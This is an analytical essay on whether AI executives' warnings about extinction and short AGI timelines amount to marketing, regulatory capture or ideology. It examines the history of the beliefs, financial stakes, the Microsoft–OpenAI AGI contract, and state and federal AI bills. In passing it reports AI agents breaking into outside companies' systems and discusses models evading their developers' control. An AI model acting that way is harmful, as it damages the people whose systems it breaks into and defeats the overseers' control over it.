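Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, made a milder version of the charge in October, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market listings at around a trillion dollars. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) wrote that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement. He joked that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He counted Coxon's and Amodei's warnings as part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

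The marketing charge is easy to defend and hard to test if it applies regardless of what speakers intend. Any statement that AI is powerful then counts as selling it, even one by somebody who wants to ban it. Three checks make the charge easier to test: whether people held the belief before they stood to gain from it, whether they gain more from it than from rival beliefs, and whether they state it even when doing so harms their interests.

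### Did the belief come before the interest?

The science writer Philip Ball holds that the AI industry imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else, and in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* he urges people to challenge it. If the industry were the source of the story, the story should have appeared at the same time as the industry or later.

Concern about AI risk is older than the companies accused of inventing it as marketing. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, recorded its history year by year in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. In 2008 she tried to contact Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, to ask why he thought it so important. The next year she stayed with people who worried about AI, and found about twenty of them in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and many more commenting on blogs.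 DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In Grace's first survey of AI experts, in 2016, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%.

David Krueger, another researcher who was in the field before these companies existed, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the story of a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false". He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, according to the testimony published on openparliament.ca.

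The evidence from the executives' own records varies in strength. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) links to a 62-page strategy discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei and Yudkowsky took part. Amodei did not work in technology then, so he had no AI company to promote.

Altman's case is less clear-cut. In Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes a February 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI did not yet exist, but Altman helped found it within months, and he was already a prominent investor in start-ups. That June, he said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

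So the industry did not invent the fear, but one reader of Grace's post pointed out that companies might still be using it. Executives could choose to repeat an old idea because it has become convenient, and evidence about 2008 can't rule that out.

A further limit, more important for timelines, is that most of this history concerns the belief that AI could be deadly. The belief that it is near has a different history. Grace recalls that in 2014 the people around her mostly thought the risks were at least a decade away. By 2017 some were saying that AGI would come within several years, and in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, people's timelines were shrinking. Short timelines thus became common while the companies were growing. Money could explain that, but so could the improvement in the models over the same years, and the order of events fits both explanations equally well.

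At least one forecaster chose his date before he had a company to promote. Shane Legg wrote on his blog in December 2009 that he had for ten years expected roughly human-level AI around 2025, and he put the average of his estimates at 2028. He co-founded DeepMind the following year. His date is near now only because time has passed, and he cannot have chosen it to suit a company he had not yet started. A critic who attributes Legg's timeline to his interests therefore has to identify interests he already had in 1999, though his case doesn't show that other forecasters were free of such motives.

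### Does the interest favour this claim over its rivals?

A motive explains why someone said one thing rather than another only if the alternative would have served the motive less well. An AI company could tell the public that its technology is powerful, near and safe. That message would seem to appeal to investors at least as much as warnings of danger do, without giving legislators a reason to intervene.

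Most of the richest technology companies have not promoted AI by warning that it could cause human extinction. About two years after the release of ChatGPT, Lovely reviewed what the heads of the largest firms had said about extinction. Nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were technology firms, and their shares had risen faster than the market, yet Elon Musk was the only current head of one who had said explicitly that AI could end humanity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips and has gained as much from AI as any company, compared AI to a microwave oven.

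Lovely also found that executives who had once spoken of extinction said less about it as their firms grew. Altman said in 2023 that humanity was heading for "the best world ever", and Amodei published a long essay in 2024 on how well things could go. If the marketing charge were right, we would expect roughly the opposite, since their companies needed more money each year.

The pattern had ended by the autumn of 2026, when Amodei was warning of a hijacked internet and calling for a slower pace while Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Somebody who thinks the warnings are advertising can point to this timing. But the warnings also came a few weeks after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, which would give a sincere person a reason to speak up.

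Serazio's own research offers better evidence about what companies think will sell. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI. Some promise entrepreneurs efficiency and empowerment, while others suggest using AI to organise a book club or help with a eulogy. Companies apparently don't mention extinction in their commercials. Fear may work better on investors than on television viewers, but a critic who claims this should provide evidence, for instance by comparing what companies tell investors in private with what they say in public.

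The check gives a different result when the claim is only that AGI is near, not that it is deadly. A company raising money does better if investors expect AGI in 2028 than if they expect it in 2060. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* sets a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, beside the record sums that AI companies are raising. Clark thinks it more likely than not that by the end of 2028 people will be able to tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and leave it to do so. This forecast can help with fundraising even if it frightens no one. Taylor's argument applies to it directly, and a reader who has only Clark's word for the date should discount the forecast.

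People can also gain from arguing that timelines are long. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, says he isn't worried about extinction, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. LeCun has long argued that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI, and his company is trying another approach, so he would gain if investors agreed with him. But he held this view for years before he had the company, and a reader who excuses him for that reason should excuse Amodei too.

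### A contract that put a price on "AGI"

OpenAI and Microsoft wrote the term "AGI" into the agreement under which Microsoft financed OpenAI, so for several years it was possible to say how much money depended on the word. The agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only up to AGI. The companies then changed the definition, and what depended on it, several times.

| Terms | What counted as AGI | What depended on it |
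|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board would decide, using the company's definition: highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI |
| 2023, as The Information later reported | Systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit for early investors | Microsoft's access, as before |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it | OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft's access to research methods, which would end by 2030 anyway |
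| 2026 | No declaration needed for the payments | OpenAI pays through 2030 however far its technology gets, up to a cap |

Under the early terms, OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by denying it had arrived. Their chief executives' public remarks tended to fit these interests. In December 2024 Altman said AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and would matter much less, which sets a low bar for it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023, in an interview that Lovely quotes, that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". In February 2025 he dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

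A reader who discounts Altman's near date because of the contract should also discount Nadella's indifference. The two men's remarks then provide hardly any evidence about when AGI will come.

The definition of AGI based on profits doesn't measure what the models can do. OpenAI was losing money and expected to keep losing it for years, so by that definition AGI was a long way off, however capable the models became. A company could also earn $100 billion from software that falls well short of human ability. Altman could have called AGI close in an interview and distant in a contract without contradicting himself, because the word had a different meaning in each.

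The bargaining is slightly better evidence than the remarks. In 2025 Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that came after AGI. A company doesn't usually bargain for protection against an event it considers impossible. But Microsoft had to worry about OpenAI declaring AGI, which OpenAI could have done without building it. That was presumably why Microsoft also wanted the panel.

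By 2026, most of the terms that might have made Altman want to escape from Microsoft had gone. In *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, Sweezy (2026) described a rewritten deal that left Microsoft free to compete with OpenAI directly. Malik (2026) reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that Microsoft also gave up its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models. Explaining Altman's talk of AGI by a wish to escape from Microsoft therefore relies on terms that no longer apply, though he still has an interest in impressing investors.

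### Do people say it at a loss?

Someone who loses money by making a claim is less likely to be making it for money. Coxon appears to have given up equity to speak. In an interview with Axios, published as *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), he said he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

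Mills gives no figure for what he lost. Alexander guesses that it was millions of dollars. Coxon also kept his equity in OpenAI. If warnings of doom raise the value of every leading AI company, as Seymour's argument implies, Coxon may have gained a little from his own posts. But he accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly just as it was preparing to sell shares, which someone trying to protect that equity would be unlikely to do.

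Critics have also questioned how much he knew. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, wrote that he had reportedly spent about six weeks at Anthropic, or at most a few months, and by his own account he had not been there long. His short stay makes him a weaker witness to how Anthropic behaves, and he did tell Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead. It matters less for his claims about the technology, because he had spent a total of three years on pretraining research at the two companies.

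Hubinger's position was different because he stayed at Anthropic. As a senior employee, he presumably holds some of its equity and would lose money if his warning led a government to stop the company's work. He could also gain if the warning made the company look important or unusually honest. Anthropic has long presented itself as more careful than the other leading companies, so candour about danger fits its brand.

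A wish to promote his employer as the careful company explains some of what Hubinger wrote better than the rest. Someone promoting that image would say that the danger is real and that the company knows how to handle it. Hubinger said that his employer had no plan. It is hard to see which customer or investor that statement would win over, so it is better evidence of his sincerity than the 10% figure is.

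His colleague Samuel Marks is quoted in Newport's *anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people this is not okay* as saying that, in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. This could mean that people worry more as they learn more. But senior employees usually own more shares too, and early employees of Anthropic may have joined because they were already worried. Marks's remark is consistent with all three explanations, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

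Anthropic's founders have a large financial interest in the company. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports stakes that work out at nearly $30 billion each. paddo quotes Amodei, one of the seven, as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. But Coxon had given up his job, while Amodei published a plan under which his company would keep building. Amodei's proposal that companies slow down together could cost him billions if the others accepted it or a government forced them to slow down, but otherwise it costs him little.

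The harm these warnings could do to the companies therefore depends on whether anyone acts on them. Fortune reported that Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon's posts by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. If such a bill has no chance of passing, an executive can issue warnings with little risk to the business. The more likely it is to pass, the less sense the warnings seem to make as marketing. Some critics reply that the companies want a law that would burden their smaller rivals, but that charge is more about regulation than marketing.

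On timelines, Daniel Kokotajlo is a better witness than Coxon or Hubinger because he specializes in them. He left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to disparage it, even though, according to Alexander, refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. His forecasts of short timelines are hardly an attempt to raise OpenAI's share price. He now works for a group that is prominent partly because of those forecasts, so Taylor's point about nonprofits still applies to him, though far less money is involved.

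All of this evidence is about whether insiders are sincere, and Seymour had already granted that they are. It refutes the crude version of the charge, that insiders say what they don't believe in order to make money. It can't show that Coxon, Hubinger or Kokotajlo judges the future well, since people also give up money for false beliefs, and a shared ideology could make many insiders wrong in the same direction.

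### Did the warnings strengthen the companies?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that AGI is near, makes an accusation that these checks can't rule out, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He thinks people who warned of imminent AGI made the companies and their technology more powerful. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus complains that they spent years worrying about machines doing what nobody intended, but didn't consider what the American government would do with a technology they had described to it as a turning point in history. When Amodei resisted the use of his models for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, turned to Altman, who signed what Marcus calls a weak contract full of loopholes.

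Fear of AI was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI, as Seymour also says. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who had long warned about the dangers of AI, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", by getting many of the founders interested in AGI and helping DeepMind raise money when few investors took it seriously. If Altman is right, the marketing charge has the order of events backwards, because people believed in the danger first and that belief helped create companies with an interest in promoting it.

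The Pentagon episode fits Marcus's claim less well. OpenAI gained from it, but Anthropic, the company best known for warning about AI, lost. It is also unclear whether talk of doom attracted the generals. A government that heard only that AI would soon win wars would have wanted it just as much, and plenty of people with no fear of extinction were making that prediction.

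## Testing the regulatory capture charge

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its standard form in 1971, when he argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. American air travel is a common example. From 1938 to 1978 a federal board decided which companies could fly between the states, and it never let a new company join the major national airlines.

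A company that warns of superhuman AI could gain in a similar way if frightened legislators write rules that suit it, even if the warning wins it no customers.

### Gebru, AlgorithmWatch and the tobacco companies

Timnit Gebru made the charge on 1 October 2026, two days after the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary safety standard at the White House. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) quotes her as saying, "What is actually happening is regulatory capture". She said that Musk, Altman and Amodei market faulty systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying for self-regulation, so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

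Gebru went further in an interview with a Chinese news site, 澎湃新闻's *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁：别让“模型失控”成为企业免责的理由* (2026). She said that an executive who worries aloud about a runaway model is telling the government that his rivals shouldn't have such models and that regulators should stay out of his way. She called the White House signing a performance. She also doubts that outside evaluators are independent. She said that METR gets money from effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and that one of them, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic.

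In April, AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making, compared AI companies with the tobacco industry. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins in December 1953, when American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to respond by asking for more research, and many industries later copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do something new by talking about a possible future catastrophe, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

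Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union's AI Act. While politicians were negotiating it in 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's words that September and then praised American companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril says she pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months later.

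The order of events fits that account less neatly. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 still regulated AI in hiring, credit and policing, and it had gained extra duties for the makers of the most powerful general models. The Commission's main proposal to loosen it came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and the usual justification was European competitiveness.

Kayser-Bril also observes that the nuclear industry always played down its own catastrophic risks. This counts against his argument, since nuclear companies had decades to try escaping regulation by admitting to those risks and didn't. Public fear of reactors brought them strict licensing and long delays, so an AI executive who only wanted to avoid rules would have had little reason to frighten people in the same way.

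### Three ways to profit from alarm

The charge covers at least three strategies, which require companies to ask for different things.

Licensing is one rule that could protect large AI companies from competition. Suppose the safety programme required for a licence costs $20 million a year. That is a thousandth of the revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million. Near-term timelines strengthen the case for licensing, because legislators are unlikely to set up an agency now for machines they expect in 2070. If a company wants licensing in order to shut out rivals, we would expect it to ask for licensing, resist exemptions for small developers, and keep asking when a real bill appears.

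Another way for a company to capture regulation is to steer lawmakers toward rules for future systems and away from liability for present ones. A legislature has limited time, and if it spends a session on runaway superintelligence, it may not get round to regulating chatbots that give children dangerous advice. We should expect a company pursuing this strategy to welcome laws about catastrophe, so long as they cost it little, and to fight laws that would let people sue over products already on sale.

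The last is self-regulation. If superhuman AI is two years away and only the companies understand it, perhaps Congress is too slow and the companies should police themselves. If this is their aim, we should expect them to support voluntary standards, evaluators they choose and pay, and federal laws that override stricter state ones.

A company cannot fully pursue both licensing and self-regulation, because an agency that can refuse a start-up a licence can also refuse the company one. Gebru's account of the executives' message includes both. If a critic counts requests for either strict or weak rules as capture, nothing a company does could count against the charge.

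AI companies may also oppose liability and favor voluntary codes because most companies dislike regulation, whatever they believe about the future. We would expect the same positions from an AI company that had never mentioned superintelligence.

### Altman in Washington and Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI development above a certain level of capability. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits. He said the licence was for systems closer to AGI and that he didn't want to burden small companies or open-source projects. Six days later he and two colleagues used a forecast about AI timelines in an argument for regulation. They wrote that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most fields, and that an international agency might have to inspect the most advanced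 projects.

Altman's testimony is the best evidence for the licensing strategy, but Gary Marcus, who testified alongside him, also wanted a new agency, with safety reviews like those for new medicines. Marcus doubted that AGI was near and had nothing to gain from protecting OpenAI. A request for licensing therefore doesn't show that the person making it wants to keep competitors out.

OpenAI had been asking for less regulation in Brussels. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had sent European officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that the AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. EU lawmakers were then considering duties for systems already on the market. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, though he soon withdrew the remark. OpenAI was asking Washington for rules on future systems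 while resisting rules on existing ones in Brussels, as we would expect under the second strategy.

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) sets out promises it collected from AI companies. Where a promise mentions particular models, it applies only to models more powerful overall than the best one the company already had, so those promises did not cover any model then on sale. The companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

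### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down, and the state's attorney general could have sued developers whose models caused great harm. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, report that critics say such proposals steer American policy towards speculative threats and away from present problems.

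If AI companies were following the second strategy, they should have liked this bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive talent out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the state's power to enforce the bill before any harm had occurred. It got many of them, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who owned an AI company, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

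The argument over catastrophe also didn't keep the legislature from addressing other AI issues. In the month before the veto, Newsom signed 17 other AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated content.

A milder bill, Senate Bill 53, became law a year later. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as complying with California's rules if they had made comparable commitments to the federal government or under a European code of practice.

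OpenAI's position on the two bills is more consistent with wanting fewer rules than with wanting licensing. Altman had also dropped his own licensing proposal by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before companies release a powerful model would be disastrous for America's lead.

### Overriding the states, and paying for elections

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. This is almost exactly the self-regulation that the charge describes. OpenAI supported its request for less regulation by writing that American AI was approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake it by 2030. But the letter's warning was about China, with no suggestion that AI might escape control.

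In May 2025 House Republicans voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the plan in the New York Times, and in July the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a later draft by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, published in June 2026, that would have overridden state laws for three years.

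Political spending split the same way. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a political committee that began with more than $100 million. It opposed what it called a patchwork of state laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta started its own committees to support candidates friendly to AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

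Leading the Future, the AI industry's richest political committee, campaigned against people who were acting on a fear of superhuman AI. If the industry had chosen that fear as its way to get favourable rules, the committee would presumably have spread it. However, Anthropic did pay to promote regulation, and critics on the right think its motive was regulatory capture.

### The same accusation from the right

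On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark of Anthropic had described his fear of the technology. Sacks also blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

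Amodei replied a week later. He said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He pointed out that Senate Bill 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard to a collection of state laws.

The exemption is a good answer to what Sacks actually said, because a company trying to keep start-ups out would be unlikely to choose a law that imposes its main duties on itself and a few giants. It is a weaker answer to a subtler version of the charge. Anthropic already published safety plans, so a duty to publish them added little work for it, while rivals that had been less careful would have to catch up. Sacks could reasonably have made that accusation, but the advantage it describes is small.

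Sacks and Gebru use the same phrase for nearly opposite complaints. Sacks thought alarm was producing too many rules, while Gebru thinks it produces self-regulation instead of rules. By September 2026 the charge was common across the political spectrum. In *Mollie Hemingway*, LaChance (2026) quotes the conservative journalist as saying that AI companies want to "keep anybody else out for decades to come". On the anti-monopoly left, Stoller (2026) wrote in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that letting AI's builders decide how the government should regulate them was more dangerous than risking what they warned about.

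Sacks's side has a financial interest too. Venture capitalists own shares in many of the start-ups that regulation might burden, so they have a reason to describe any regulation as capture.

### The White House accord

In 2026 the American government moved towards self-regulation well before the executives signed anything. Early in the year Altman told Congress that he preferred funding for testing to a formal approval system, according to The Next Web (2026). In June Trump signed an executive order on AI that was much weaker than an earlier draft. The Next Web reported that a mandatory 90-day review had become a voluntary 30-day one, and attributed the change to the pro-industry faction in the White House. In August the White House drew up a voluntary process for vetting models before release and, Forlini (2026) reported, planned to share the details only with selected companies.

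The signatories of the 29 September accord included Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sundar Pichai of Google (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company promised to have strong internal controls, bring in an independent auditor to check them, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Some were already doing part of this. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, but for now nobody could enforce them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him saying of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other."

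This is the outcome that Gebru said the companies wanted, and her complaint about it is fair. But it is hard to credit the outcome to warnings of doom, because Zuckerberg and Huang, who had ridiculed such warnings, got the same terms as Amodei, who had issued them. On the day of the signing, Trump also promised never to stifle a technology that he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Given that view, he would probably have offered the companies self-regulation even if none of them had ever mentioned extinction. The public's fear seems to have made him want an agreement to show people, and his enthusiasm for AI explains why it was so weak.

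People who believed the warnings most firmly were asking for government regulation instead. Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had published a letter to the Senate from a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and two groups that campaign against extinction risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The signatories said that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and a guarantee that states could go further than Congress. So people can believe in the danger and still reject everything that the companies would gain from self-regulation.

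The companies disagreed in September about how far to go. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the company most supportive of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A month later, Anthropic was defending its own draft bill, which it had been showing to members of Congress and which Politico had obtained. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's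 control. Independent evaluators would inspect the companies, which could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains why the bill angered people who worry about AI safety. Under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves, so companies could shop for the least demanding one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities also paid for the ratings. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, such as Senate Bill 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year before.

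The Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model, so only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules. Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, had recently said that AI might be fully able to improve itself the following year. A company that believed this should want rules that officials could change within weeks. Either Anthropic's lobbyists weren't acting on Clark's forecast, or they had a stronger worry. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic was more afraid of the government targeting it than of weak enforcement across the industry. The administration had already been hostile to Anthropic, so even a company that sincerely expected rapid progress might have wanted to limit officials' power over it.

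The draft fits the future-systems strategy less well. It concerned only catastrophes, but it left in place state laws that address present harms in child safety and several other areas.

After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The company's spokesperson defended the bill as a version of policies Anthropic had promoted openly since June.

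By 4 December members of Congress had proposed bills that would require more of the companies than either the accord or Anthropic's draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

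These bills make the predictions unusually easy to test. A company that wants to shut out rivals has a reason to support MONITOR's approval system, perhaps while seeking conditions that small developers can't meet. A company that talks about future machines to escape present liability has a reason to fight SAFE's liability rules, which would apply to present-day incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. A company that sincerely warns about losing control of AI should support at least one bill that would let someone else order it to stop.

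### The predictions against the conduct

| Strategy | Conduct that fits | Conduct that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| A licence that shuts out rivals | Altman's request to the Senate in 2023 | Altman's later opposition to approval before release; OpenAI, Google and Meta against SB 1047; Anthropic's support for SB 53, which spares start-ups |
| Rules for future systems in place of present liability | OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels; the limited scope of the 2023 commitments | OpenAI, Google and Meta against SB 1047; Anthropic's draft, which leaves child safety laws alone |
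| Self-regulation | OpenAI's request for protection from state laws; the White House accord; company-paid evaluators in Anthropic's draft | Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its opposition to the ten-year ban on state laws |

The charge that AI companies want to regulate themselves has the strongest evidence, especially against OpenAI. The charge that they want licensing has the weakest, because the company that had asked for a licence opposed the idea when it might have got one. The evidence on Anthropic is mixed, because it supported some rules that bound it and then drafted others that would have protected it.

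But self-regulation is also the strategy that depends least on stories about superhuman AI. Google and Meta wanted light rules and fought SB 1047 without making warnings of extinction their main argument. To prove that the warnings are part of a plan for regulatory capture, a critic would need to show that the companies issuing them seek or obtain something the others don't. The clearest difference so far is that Anthropic has supported more regulation than its rivals.

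### What a proven case would show about timing

Suppose a journalist found a memo in which a chief executive told his lobbyists to say that AGI would arrive by 2028, because senators would let the industry write its own rules if they believed it. The memo would prove attempted capture and give everyone a reason to reject the rules he proposed, but it wouldn't show that the date was wrong. He might have picked the date because it was useful, or he might already have believed it.

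The chemical company DuPont was once in a comparable position. It was the largest maker of CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. It resisted regulation for years, then supported international limits in 1986, when it had a good chance of leading the market for substitutes. DuPont may well have backed the limits to get ahead of its competitors, but the hole in the ozone layer was still real, and people knew this because British scientists in Antarctica had measured it.

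## Testing the ideology charge

Unlike the charges of marketing and regulatory capture, the charge of ideology can apply to a forecaster who wants nothing from the public. Critics who make this charge say that the builders of AI expect superhuman machines because they belong to movements that have long awaited them, much as members of an end-times church expect the Last Judgment. Seymour conceded that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, which weakens the crude marketing charge but not the charge of ideology, since ideological believers can be sincere.

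Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the fullest case for the ideology charge in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal First Monday in 2024. Torres had belonged for years to one of the movements in the bundle, longtermism, whose members think that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

### Seven movements in one acronym

Gebru and Torres asked why AGI became a goal. Earlier attempts to build it had mostly failed, and they didn't think misguided optimism explained why so many organisations kept trying. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, they drew on writings by leading figures in the push for AGI, investigative journalism about projects and their funding, and historical scholarship on eugenics and transhumanism.

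The acronym covers seven movements:

- Transhumanism: the belief that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically.
- Extropianism: the first organised form of transhumanism, which grew up in the early 1990s around Max More's Extropy Institute.
- Singularitarianism: the expectation that an AI will improve itself until it far surpasses people.
- Cosmism: in the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the hope that humanity's successors will settle space and re-engineer the universe.
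- Rationalism: a community, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to help people form true beliefs and make good decisions.
- Effective altruism: a community that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good.
- Longtermism: the view about the far future that Torres once held.

The label began as shorthand. Torres explained in a 2023 conversation with Gebru, published by Truthdig as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that their drafts had become unmanageable because the same people kept turning up in several movements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, is a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, expects a singularity, has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism.

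Besides this overlap in membership, Gebru and Torres give other reasons for treating the movements as one bundle. They argue that the movements all descend from transhumanism and share an eschatology, a story about humanity's final fate, in which AGI brings either paradise or extinction. They also argue that prominent members talk a great deal about IQ and have shown the prejudices of the old eugenicists, for example by approvingly citing Charles Murray, whom Torres calls a noted racist. Finally, they say that billionaires such as Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who accept at least part of the vision, have helped to put tens of billions of dollars behind it.

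### From eugenics to AGI

The claimed descent starts with Francis Galton, who founded eugenics in Victorian Britain. His followers wanted some people to have more children and others to have fewer or none. Some twentieth-century eugenicists then argued against stopping at the best possible human, since it might be possible to go beyond humanity altogether. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later.

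From the late 1980s a new generation of transhumanists took up the idea, hoping that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI could transform people within a single lifetime. Gebru and Torres call this second-wave eugenics. Its supporters say it differs from the old kind because it leaves the choice to individuals, but Torres doubts it would stay voluntary in practice.

Goertzel is the link to AGI. In 2007 he and a colleague published the first book on the subject, and he later wrote a cosmist manifesto. Gebru told Truthdig that she had expected the connection between AGI and eugenics to be subtle, but that reading Goertzel convinced her it was direct, because he wanted AGI in order to create beings that were no longer human. The movements then provided money, and Gebru's example is Anthropic, which she said had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism.

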